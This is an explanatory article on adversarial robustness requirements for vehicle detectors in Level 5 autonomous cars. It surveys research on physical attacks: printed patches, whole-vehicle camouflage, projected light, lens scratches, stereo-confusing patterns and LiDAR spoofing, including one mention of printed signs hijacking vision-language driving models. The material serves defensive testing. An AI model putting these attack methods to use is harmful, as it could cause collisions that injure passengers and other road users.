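# Adversarial robustness requirements for vehicle detection in Level 5 autonomous driving

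## Level 5 driving, vehicle detectors and adversarial inputs

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct outputs even when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The vehicle detector in an automated car is one model that needs it. The detector turns camera images or laser measurements into boxes around nearby cars, vans and lorries. The car may drive into a van if an attacker makes the detector miss it, or brake hard in moving traffic if an attacker makes the detector report a van that does not exist. A human driver can catch either mistake at the lower levels of automation, but at Level 5, the top of the usual scale, there is no driver to do so, and the system has to work on practically any road that a human could drive.

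### The SAE levels

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. The level depends on who or what steers and sets the speed, watches the road and responds to it, and takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, which is called fallback. It also depends on the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.

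| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | A user who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
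| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Like Level 4, Level 5 has no human fallback. When the system cannot continue, it must bring the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping. This works only if some part of the system detects a problem. A detector that outputs an empty lane where a van is standing raises no alarm, so the fallback may never start. Remote staff do not solve this problem either, because they too depend on the vehicle detecting something first. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle detects a large object and stops, and only then does a remote assistant look through its cameras, recognise an empty bag and clear the vehicle to drive over it.

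Only Level 5 has an unlimited design domain. Under SAE's standard, the system must handle every road and all conditions in its region of the world in which a typically skilled human driver could reasonably operate an ordinary car. In white-out snow, on flooded roads or on glare ice, the car may pull over and wait. Legal and business limits do not disqualify a system, so one that can drive all over the United States but may not cross into Canada can still be Level 5. A strange pattern on the back of a van does not stop a human from driving, so by SAE's standard a road on which someone has placed such a pattern stays inside the Level 5 domain, and the manufacturer cannot exclude it from the specification.

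A Level 5 label does not show that a vehicle's detector is robust to adversarial inputs. SAE International calls its levels descriptive and attaches no performance requirements to them. Manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed the system to do, and SAE holds that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. The robustness requirements for Level 5 therefore have to be derived from the driving task.

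### What is on the road in December 2026

The driverless taxis that Waymo, Tesla and Motional run in the United States are all Level 4. Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026) and provides more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week (InsideEVs, *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*). Webb, Smith and colleagues, who work on safety at Waymo, class its system as Level 4 in *Waymo's safety methodologies and safety readiness determinations* and describe how the company judges readiness separately for each operational design domain.

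Those domains have geographic boundaries. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to California's Public Utilities Commission concerns an expansion of one of them, and a Waymo map of Northern California shades the extra territory that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. In November 2026, the company added three neighbourhoods to its 210-square-mile service area in Los Angeles, though riders still cannot take a Waymo to the international airport.

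Tesla serves riders only in Texas and Florida, according to the public-radio report *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (TPR, 2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counted 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos in the Texas register of automated vehicles on 17 November, but registration does not mean that a car is carrying anyone. About half of the registered Teslas are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. They opened to the public in Austin in September and reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). SAE's levels do not depend on a car's controls, so the lack of a steering wheel does not make the Cybercab Level 5. The columnist 驾驶美学 writes in *特斯拉获L4级自动驾驶认证，技术真的达到标准了吗？* (2026) that Tesla assessed the Cybercab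 itself and declared it Level 4 under a Texas law that took effect in May 2026. The column also says that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is reviewing about 1,000 of the vehicles and has not found a violation so far. The column is self-published, so its account of the regulatory details deserves some caution.

Motional, a Hyundai Motor Group joint venture, has opened a Level 4 service in Las Vegas, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai goes driverless in Las Vegas, but consumers face a longer road*. Tesla's supervised system for private cars, which the newspaper calls "Level 2++", still needs a driver to watch the road constantly. SAE has no such level and rejects fractional ones.

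None of these services claims to be Level 5. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (2026) cites NHTSA's position that consumers cannot buy a vehicle with Level 5 technology. It illustrates the gap between the levels with the floods of May 2026, when Waymo suspended or restricted some operations in Atlanta and San Antonio. The floods are a poor example, because SAE would also let a Level 5 car stop when roads are flooded. The maps of where these services operate illustrate the gap better.

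Gabriel Seiberth of the engineering firm EDAG Group calls Level 5 technically impossible in Auto.cz's *Autonomní řízení úrovně 5 je utopie, víme to od začátku, říká inženýr*. He argues that developers train a model and then freeze it, so it fails in situations that the training did not cover, and that a fleet of ten million cars would meet even an extremely rare situation every day. His arithmetic about fleets is sound, but he also wants a Level 5 car to manage without advance mapping. That is a stricter requirement than SAE's, since one of SAE's own examples of Level 5 is a vehicle that can use all mapped US roads that a human could navigate. An attacker who deliberately creates unfamiliar situations makes either requirement harder to meet.

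### From the sensor to the brake

A camera records a van standing in the lane forty metres ahead as a patch of pixels. LiDAR sends out pulses of infrared laser light and turns each echo into a point with three coordinates, and together these points form a point cloud. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) describes the weaknesses of this kind of data. The points are sparse and come in no fixed order, and a surface that absorbs the pulse or lets it through leaves no points, so it looks the same as empty space in the data.

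The detector takes the image, the point cloud or both and outputs a list of boxes, usually with a class ("van") and a confidence score for each. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next and calculates how fast each object is moving. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they confirm an object, and keep a confirmed object for a short time after the detections stop. The planner predicts where everything will be and calculates a path and a speed, which the control system turns into a brake command. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on automated vehicles' perception, that every stage relies on the one before it being correct. If the van is missing from the detector's list for long enough, the planner plans as if the road were clear. Kim and Kaur warn that a false object can also do harm, by triggering emergency braking that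 injures the passengers.

Detectors come in a few main types. A 2D image detector such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN draws boxes on a single camera image, so a separate step must estimate the distance to the van. A multi-camera bird's-eye-view detector extracts features from several cameras and projects them onto a common ground plane to locate the van on it. LiDAR detectors first sort the scattered points into a grid, which a neural network then processes. VoxelNet and SECOND use small 3D cells called voxels, while PointPillars uses vertical columns. Fusion detectors combine sensors, either by merging the data or features early on or by matching the finished boxes from separate detectors. Many cars also carry radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and works better in fog and rain but has a coarser resolution.

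### How to score a detector and an attack

Evaluators judge a predicted box by comparing it with one that a human has drawn or checked. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together; for 3D boxes, volume replaces area. For example, a car seen from above is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box is the same size but 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 3 × 2 = 6 square metres and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10, so the IoU is 0.6. This box counts as correct under a threshold of 0.5 but as an error under 0.7, which benchmarks often use for cars.

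Mean average precision (mAP) is calculated from these verdicts. Suppose a scene has four cars and the detector outputs five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of real cars found so far. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth car, so precision for that car counts as 0. The mean of these four numbers, about 0.69, is the average precision for cars, though benchmarks differ in how they sample and smooth the precision values. If the same detector had an average precision of 0.51 for pedestrians, its mAP would be 0.60.

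Now an attacker tries to hide the three cars that the detector had found, and the detector misses one of them. The attack success rate is 1 in 3, or 33%. Counting the fourth car, which the detector missed even without the attack, would raise the rate to 2 in 4, or 50%, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which targets were counted.

The two scores can also diverge. In a benchmark with tens of thousands of cars, hiding one from the detector leaves mAP almost unchanged, even if it is the car directly in front. A high mAP is therefore weak evidence of safety under attack.

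### Adversarial inputs

Write x for the sensor data, f for the detector and y for the correct boxes. The loss L is a number that grows as the detector's output moves away from y. An attacker adds a change d and looks for the one that does the most damage:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d in D

D is the set of changes that the attacker can make, and the realism of an experiment depends mostly on how the researchers choose it. In much of the work on image models, D contains every change that shifts no pixel by more than a few brightness steps, so that people do not notice it. This choice is mathematically convenient but makes little sense for a car, because the attacker would have to alter the image after the camera had recorded it. Somebody with that much access to the car's computers could probably interfere with the brakes directly instead.

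If the attacker is a stranger at the roadside, D contains only the changes to the measurements that a printed pattern, an object, a light or a laser can cause. This makes D narrower in some ways. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a single pattern has to work in frame after frame as the car approaches and the angle, size and light change, so the attacker has to raise the average loss over many views of the same object. D is wider in other ways, because a sticker can be large and in plain sight as long as nobody thinks it matters. For a point cloud, the plus sign in x + d means adding, moving or deleting points, and the attacker's equipment limits which points those can be. Kim and Kaur judge point clouds to be less susceptible than images, though they note that attacks on LiDAR have become more frequent and more sophisticated.

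A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A white-box attacker knows the detector's structure and trained weights, and can calculate which small change to the input raises the loss fastest. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, but can query the detector and watch its outputs, or develop the attack on a similar public model and hope that it carries over. Companies do not usually publish the detectors in their cars, so the black-box case is closer to what a passer-by could attempt. The white-box case still matters because weights can leak, and a defence that depends on their secrecy would then fail. A serious test also includes an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, but even if that attack fails, another might succeed.

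The published experiments cover these possibilities unevenly. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 papers from 2019 to 2025, selected from 124 candidates. Most examine attacks on one kind of sensor at a time, and the survey lists limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

Rain, dirt on a lens and sensor noise can produce the same incorrect bounding boxes as an attack. Heavy rain, fog and snow disrupt LiDAR measurements, and reflective surfaces can cause false readings. But rain does not depend on the detector's weights, so a detector that misses one car in a thousand in wet weather will spread many of those misses over distant or half-hidden cars, where they do little harm. An attacker can concentrate the misses on one nearby car for several seconds, although a dirty lens also spoils one frame after another. A Level 5 detector has to withstand both natural disturbances and attacks, but ordinary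 test drives measure how often natural errors occur and give almost no information about the worst case that someone could deliberately cause.

### Four requirements

A detector of this kind needs training data with correct labels for vehicles in ordinary, rare and manipulated scenes. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) note in *All You Need for Object Detection* that recordings seldom capture critical events and that labelling takes a lot of human work. What the detector learns from simulated scenes must also hold for real sensors on real roads. It must produce bounding boxes soon enough for the car to brake, even with any defences running. Developers also need a way to find its rare failures in simulation without running an impractical number of tests.

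Much of the research on all four uses the same public resources. KITTI, released in 2012 by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, contains camera and LiDAR recordings made in and around Karlsruhe. nuScenes, from a company that is now part of Motional, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. It matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, so its mAP figures are not comparable with KITTI's. The Waymo Open Dataset contains camera and LiDAR recordings from Waymo's vehicles in several US cities. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator in which researchers can set the weather, place other vehicles and simulate a car's camera and LiDAR data.

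## Attacks on camera-based detection

### How a pattern hides or creates a vehicle

A typical camera detector calculates confidence scores for thousands of candidate boxes in each image. It discards boxes that score below a threshold, and where several of the remaining boxes overlap on one object, it usually keeps only the highest-scoring one. Each score depends on a region of the image called the receptive field, which is often larger than the box. A pattern anywhere in that region can change the score, even if it covers only a small part of a vehicle or lies next to it.

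Many detectors add up the evidence for a vehicle into a number z and convert it into a score between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In a hypothetical example, three candidate boxes cover a van, the score threshold is 0.5, and somebody sticks a pattern on the van's lower doors.

| Candidate box | z, no pattern | Score, no pattern | z, with pattern | Score, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight around the van | 2.3 | 0.91 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
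| Slightly too low | 1.5 | 0.82 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Upper half of the van only | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

Without the pattern, the detector reports the tight box. The pattern pushes the first two boxes' scores below the threshold but hardly affects the third, so the detector still reports a van, but with a box that is too small. To hide the van, the attacker has to push all three scores below 0.5, whereas creating a false van only requires raising one box's score above it. For example, if a pattern raises z from −3.0 to 0.2 for a box on empty road, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.55 and the detector reports a vehicle. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would bring back the tight box around the real van but would also make false vans easier to create.

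### Printed patches

A patch attack requires control of a flat area on or near the target vehicle. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey that treats robust vision as a condition for Level 5, describes a printed patch on a car's bonnet that made the detector YOLOv3 miss the car both indoors and outdoors. It also describes posters that blend into the road surface and make 3D detectors report objects that do not exist. In a third attack, researchers placed objects near the target vehicle without altering it. Several bird's-eye-view detectors became less accurate, which suggests that they rely heavily on an object's surroundings.

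A black-box attack depends heavily on how well a patch transfers from one model to another. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a patch jointly on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on a third detector, SSD. For the dataset tests, they pasted it digitally onto objects in MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. On MS-COCO, SSD's mAP was 56.9% with a plain grey patch, 52.1% with a plain white one and 32.1% with the adversarial one. On PASCAL VOC, the figures were 49.3%, 43.8% and 26.3%. Any patch hides part of the object, so the gap between the white and adversarial patches is the better estimate of the pattern's own effect. That gap is about 20 points on MS-COCO and 18 on PASCAL VOC.

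Keeping a detector's weights secret still gives some protection. When Zhu and colleagues designed a patch on both YOLOv5 and SSD, SSD's mAP on MS-COCO fell to 21.0%. The joint patch was slightly less effective against a known target than an older patch designed on YOLOv5 alone. On PASCAL VOC, the joint patch reduced YOLOv5's mAP to 19.15%, while the older one reduced it to 18.55%.

These scores average over all object classes, so they do not show how often the patches hide vehicles. In the simulator tests, the researchers put patches on the backs and sides of trucks in CARLA and viewed the trucks from several directions. In the physical tests, they photographed printed patches under controlled conditions and in real scenes, including outdoor scenes with vehicles. They claim high success rates in the real world, but for both kinds of test they publish only example images, without counts, distances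 or angles. The images show that a printed patch can hide a vehicle, but they are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Whole-vehicle camouflage

A flat patch is hard to see from the side, but an attacker who covers a whole car can keep part of the pattern in view from every direction. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed camouflage of this kind against multi-camera bird's-eye-view detectors. Earlier camouflage aimed to lower detection scores in single images, while theirs targets the detector's ground-plane features. They adjusted the pattern to make these features more like those of the same scene without the car. The car affects only about 3% of the ground plane, so they compared features only in the area around it. When they compared the whole plane instead, the attack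 had almost no effect.

The digital results come from the CARLA simulator. The researchers first adapted the detectors to simulated images because models trained on real driving data performed poorly on them. They then designed the camouflage using BEVFormer-base and tested it on other detectors.

| Detector | Average precision in CARLA, normal paint | Average precision in CARLA, camouflage | Detections lost on the real car |
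|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 47.0% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | – |
| BEVDet-R50 | – | – | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | – | – | 42.1% |

Five older camouflage patterns left BEVFormer-base with an average precision of at least 0.559, and an older patch left it at 0.601. Lyu and colleagues did not redesign those patterns for their set-up, which puts the older methods at a disadvantage. All the 3D detectors in the simulated tests belong to the BEVFormer family, so these tests provide little evidence about transfer to different designs. However, Lyu and colleagues' camouflage also roughly halved the accuracy of three other models that mark the areas vehicles occupy on the ground plane.

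The CARLA tests placed the camouflaged car 10, 15, 25 and 40 metres away, in six directions around the cameras. Average precision was 0.253 over all combinations, but ranged from 0.001 to 0.641. The highest value, at 15 metres, is slightly above the detector's overall score for the normally painted car, so the camouflage probably did nothing there. The lowest, in the same direction at 40 metres, is harder to interpret because the detector is weaker at long range anyway and the results do not include a separate score for normal paint at each distance.

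In the physical test, the researchers printed the camouflage, stuck it onto a full-size Audi and recorded the car with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They collected 150 samples each with normal paint, an older camouflage and the new one, at various distances and angles. The last column of the table gives the share of cars that the detector found with normal paint but missed with the new camouflage. This share averages 51.18% for the three detectors that were not used to design the camouflage. The older camouflage, designed for 2D detectors, removed between 29% and 43% of detections. The researchers did not test a random pattern on the real car, so part of both effects may come from the car's unusual appearance. The success rates also do not show whether the car disappears for a full second or flickers from frame to frame.

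In CARLA, fine-tuning on 500 camouflaged samples restored BEVFormer-base's average precision to 0.615, but BEVFormer-small's to only 0.479. These tests appear to reuse the same camouflage, so they do not show how well the detectors would perform against a new pattern designed to fool the retrained models. An attacker needs a new design for a different class of vehicle, because each pattern fits one vehicle's shape.

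### Projected light and false images

Light attacks leave no pattern on the vehicle, but the attacker usually has to have a projector, screen or lamp in view of the car's cameras at the right moment. Gupta and Passerone describe electronic displays that show a false pedestrian or vehicle and can cause emergency braking. LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice can leave stripes across the image, because many cameras read an image row by row. Retroreflective patches look ordinary by day and change the image only when the approaching car's headlights illuminate them, so the attacker doesn't need a lamp.

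The experiments with LEDs and retroreflective patches targeted traffic-sign recognition. They show that the optical effects reach the camera, but they do not measure how often a detector misses a vehicle. Written signs can also mislead vehicles that use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. Such attacks succeeded in 81.8% of tests on the driving model DriveLM and in over 87% of physical tests with a robot vehicle, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

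### Marks on the lens

An attacker can also mark the camera instead of the scene. A translucent sticker on the lens adds the same pattern to every image, so an inspector can spot it fairly easily. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang et al., 2026) studies small scratches on a lens or its protective cover, which look like ordinary wear. The attacker needs access to the parked car once. Later, light from another vehicle's headlights, or sunlight reflected off that vehicle, scatters at the scratch and leaves a bright streak near the vehicle in the image, distorting the visual cues to its distance.

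The researchers first added simulated streaks to 892 nuScenes frames. Models that estimate depth from a single image placed the target vehicle up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. The distance estimates of 3D detectors shifted much less, by at most 8.5% on average, but these detectors missed 5% to 8% of targets by day and under 1% at night. Random scratches moved the 3D detectors' distance estimates by no more than 1.3%, so ordinary wear does not produce the same effect. On new scenes and vehicles in similar positions, optimised scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect on the depth models, depending on the model and the light.

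Physical tests with scratched acrylic and glass covers produced strong effects only at certain light angles. By day, a stationary SUV appeared up to 10.7% closer, with clear peaks in the effect when the light came from 15° and 45° off the camera's axis. At night, it appeared up to 16.9% farther away with the light at 15°. When headlights shone straight into the camera, the 3D detector missed the vehicle in every frame with a scratched cover, compared with 6.1% of frames with a clean one. High beams blinded both cameras, so some of these failures can occur without an attack.

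As a vehicle drove towards the cameras, the scratch had the strongest effect between about 15 and 30 metres. In the worst case, it raised the depth model's distance estimate from roughly 20 metres to 26. A planner relying on that estimate would overestimate the available road by about six metres. The tests used the estimate from a clean camera as their reference, so these figures show the shift caused by the scratch, not the full error in distance.

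### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without relying on such cues. An object appears at slightly different positions in the left and right images, and the difference in pixels is the disparity d. The distance is

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. If f is 1,000 and B is 0.3 metres, a van 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. Software finds this number by shifting one image against the other until they match. If the van has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 match almost as well as 30, and these would put the van at 15 or 7.5 metres.

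*DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the problem with repeating patterns as C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), where C measures the mismatch at pixel x for disparity d, s is the spacing of the pattern and n is any whole number. It reports that plain repetition in a small patch is not enough, since the estimated distance was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a more successful test, in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. Part of the car then appeared close enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement doesn't give the distance or the size of the error, but it says that a small pattern can suffice if the attacker places it well, and that regular structures such as fences can cause similar errors without an attacker.

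In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), Zhao, Huai and colleagues covered a whole vehicle with a pattern that makes its estimated depth merge with the background. They tested it in the CARLA simulator at 3 to 30 metres and from all sides. With normal paint, 57% to 79% of the vehicle's pixels stood out from the background depth, depending on the stereo model. With the pattern, 6% to 8% did. When the researchers fed the results into Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, it hit the patterned vehicle in 62% to 76% of runs and never hit the normally painted one. Two older patches caused collisions in 4% to 17% of runs. A pattern designed on one stereo model also worked on two others, though less well on the one whose structure differed more.

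Evidence from physical tests is much more limited. Zhao and colleagues used a 3D-printed car at 1:30 scale and a pair of phone cameras. This setup cannot reproduce the print quality, reflections and viewing distances of a full-size car. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a test of printed stereo patches with a ground vehicle and cameras at the height of those on a typical SUV, but the vehicle approached only from 10 metres to 2 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers those 8 metres in about 0.6 seconds, so the test provides little evidence about attacks at ordinary road speeds.

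### Which camera detectors hold up better

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on nuScenes images. It used only digital attacks, which changed either the whole image slightly or a patch in the middle of each object. Some attacks targeted the object's predicted class and others its predicted position, orientation and speed. The main measure was the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and size. Only one model averaged above 0.2 across these attacks, while most scored around 0.4 or 0.5 on clean images.

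High accuracy on clean images did not predict robustness. BEVFormer-base with several input frames had the best clean score, 0.518, but scored only 0.145 under attack. DETR3D, which locates objects without a separate depth estimate, scored 0.422 on clean images and 0.176 under attack. Among models that estimate depth, those with better estimates were more robust. BEVDepth scored about 40% higher under attack than BEVDet, which differs only in its depth module. Larger versions of the same network also tended to be more robust.

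The evidence on bird's-eye-view detectors is mixed. Xie and colleagues found no clear advantage over single-camera designs when the attack targeted the object's class. When it targeted position, BEVDepth scored about 53% higher than a comparable single-camera model. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023) found bird's-eye-view detectors less robust overall and attributes this to the many redundant features they compute for the whole 3D space, all of which an attack can corrupt. Its attacks raised the detectors' overall training loss without separating class from position, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither result justifies choosing a bird's-eye-view design for its robustness alone.

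Using several frames helped when only the latest one was under attack. BEVDepth's score rose from 0.149 to 0.214 when it could also use a clean earlier frame. But when every frame was under attack, BEVFormer-base scored slightly lower with information from earlier frames (0.145) than without it (0.159). A camouflaged van appears in every frame once it comes into view, so an attack on every frame is closer to what a car would face.

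Adversarial patches can transfer from one camera-based detector to another. A patch designed on FCOS3D, a single-camera detector, cut the mean average precision of PETR, a multi-camera detector, by more than 70% relative to a random patch of the same size. An attacker can therefore design an effective patch without access to the target detector's weights.

### What a camera detector must withstand

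A Level 5 camera detector should keep reporting real vehicles at the right distance, and report none on empty road, in all of these tests:

- **Patches:** Testers put printed patches on the backs and sides of cars, vans and trucks, and compare them with plain patches of the same size. They use patches designed on the detector itself and on other models.
- **Camouflage:** Testers cover a full-size vehicle and record it from all sides at 10 to 40 metres and beyond. They score each combination of distance and angle separately, with normal paint and a random pattern as controls.
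- **False vehicles:** Testers place posters on the road and images of vehicles on roadside screens, and count the false boxes.
- **Light:** Testers project patterns onto vehicles and aim flickering lamps at the cameras, by day and at night.
- **Lens damage:** Testers scratch the camera cover and vary the angle of sunlight and headlights. They compare the estimated distance of an approaching vehicle with a measured one, particularly between 15 and 30 metres.
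- **Repeated patterns:** Testers put stripes and grids on vehicles and park vehicles beside ordinary fences, and record the error in stereo depth.
- **Duration:** In every test, the pattern or damage stays in place throughout the approach, and testers record the longest unbroken run of errors as well as the average.
- **Adaptive attacks:** After each change to the detector or its defences, testers design new patterns against the changed system.

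## Attacks on LiDAR-based detection

### How light and mirrors falsify distance

A printed pattern can hide a van from a camera, but it does not change the van's shape, and LiDAR mostly measures shape. To fool a LiDAR detector, an attacker has to change the points that the sensor records. The sensor calculates each point from the direction of its laser beam and the time the light takes to come back:

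r = c × t / 2

Here r is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 0.3 metres per nanosecond) and t is the time between the pulse and its echo. Dividing by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo from a van 40 metres away arrives after about 267 nanoseconds, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres.

A basic LiDAR sensor treats any suitable pulse of light as an echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from another laser arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a surface 15 metres away, even if the road there is empty. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao et al., 2020) assumes that an attacker can set the distance, height and angle of a false point by timing the pulse. Outside light can also interfere with a real echo so that the sensor records no point.

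A mirror makes a LiDAR sensor measure a false distance without any extra light source. The beam travels a metres to the mirror and b metres on to an object, then returns by the same route, so the sensor measures r = a + b. The sensor cannot detect that the beam changed direction, so if a is 10 and b is 8, it places a point 18 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there is no object. A car reflected in the mirror produces a car-shaped group of points, called a phantom.

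### Lasers that add or erase points

Injection adds false points, usually to create a phantom vehicle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) reproduced a known laser attack indoors and fed the resulting points into Baidu's Apollo software. Apollo reported no obstacle in any of these simple trials. A real vehicle about seven metres away spans a much wider angle and returns many more points than their laser could fake.

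Detectors have to recognise real cars that return few points because they are far away or half-hidden. Sun and colleagues exploited this by injecting fake cars with similarly few points 5 to 8 metres ahead, where a real car in plain view would return far more. About 140 well-placed points were enough, according to *ATLAS*, a benchmark for LiDAR attacks (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026). *ATLAS* also describes a later device that can inject 4,200 points and produced false detections in PointPillars and SECOND at rates of 51% to 98%. Another device used electromagnetic interference to inject 16,000 points.

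Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable fingerprint. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes synchronised injection as impractical against such sensors. Removal attacks are harder to rule out, because the attacker only has to spoil the real echo, not imitate it.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) presents a removal attack that can work even on sensors with fingerprinting. The attack device sends rapid pulses only while the sensor scans the direction of the target. It fires only after it detects the sensor's own pulse, so it misses some scans. Earlier experiments had attacked vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less, so the researchers built equipment that tracks a faster car and aims at its sensor, and measured how often removal succeeded at different speeds and distances.

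The researchers also attacked a test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a private road at night. They kept the removal tests to 5 km/h for safety, so they show the effect on a complete driving system only at walking pace. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Qingzhao Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that removal leads to a collision when the attack is almost continuous, the hidden object is close, and the car relies mainly on LiDAR. Laser attacks can also disturb the car's estimate of its own position or slow the detector down.

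### Deceptive objects

Some attackers change the scene itself, which the sensor then measures correctly. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) describes shapes that researchers have designed to sit on a car's roof like luggage and fool detectors. The designer usually has to calculate the shape for a particular detector. Attacks with a laser or mirror do not depend on the detector in this way, because they falsify the measurements before any detector processes them.

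Bouferroum and colleagues describe two simpler cases. In the first, mats on the road absorb the laser light or reflect it away, which removes the ground points from that patch, and a detector may then report a car there. The mistake probably occurs because a real car also leaves a gap in the ground points behind it. In the second, ordinary cardboard boxes beside the road caused cautious planners to stop the vehicle permanently. A more robust detector would not help in this case, because the boxes are real objects.

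### ATLAS

Zhang, Panse and colleagues built ATLAS to test modern detectors against injection and removal attacks. They started with 195 driving sequences of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset and made twelve attacked versions, totaling more than 460,000 point clouds. Each attack lasts 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds, and is followed by an attack-free period of the same length.

Six versions contain phantom vehicles. The researchers copied the points of real vehicles from Waymo recordings and placed them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car, up to 3 metres to either side. They deleted phantom points that real surfaces would have hidden, and real points that the phantom would have hidden. Each phantom has 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points. In three versions, the phantom keeps a constant distance from the car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other three, it stays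 in one place on the road, like a parked vehicle, and the car comes within 15 to 20 metres of it at the end of the attack.

The other six versions remove points from a sector aimed at a real vehicle, at rates taken from Sato and colleagues' hardware measurements. A 10-degree sector loses 97% of its points, a 20-degree sector loses all of them, and sectors of 50 and 60 degrees lose 90%.

A phantom attack succeeds if the detector outputs a box whose IoU with the phantom's box is at least 0.7. A removal attack succeeds if no output box reaches that IoU with the real vehicle's box. The table gives results for two removal settings and for the hardest injection setting, with 500–1,000 points at a fixed place on the road.

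| Detector | Frames used | mAP, no attack | mAP, injection | Phantoms accepted | Vehicles hidden, 20° | Vehicles hidden, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 68.1 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
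| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 54% | 99% | 54% |

The mAP column shows almost no sign of the phantoms. PTT accepted half of them without losing any mAP, and seven of the nine detectors lost less than one percentage point. Raising the confidence threshold would not solve the problem, because for most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the phantom detections had a confidence above 0.7.

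Removing the points from a 20-degree sector hid nearly every target because it left nothing to detect. A 10-degree sector hid only 68% to 90% of targets, probably because it is too narrow to cover a nearby car. At 10 metres, it is about 1.75 metres wide. The widest sectors left a tenth of the points in place, and the detectors that use several frames made better use of those points.

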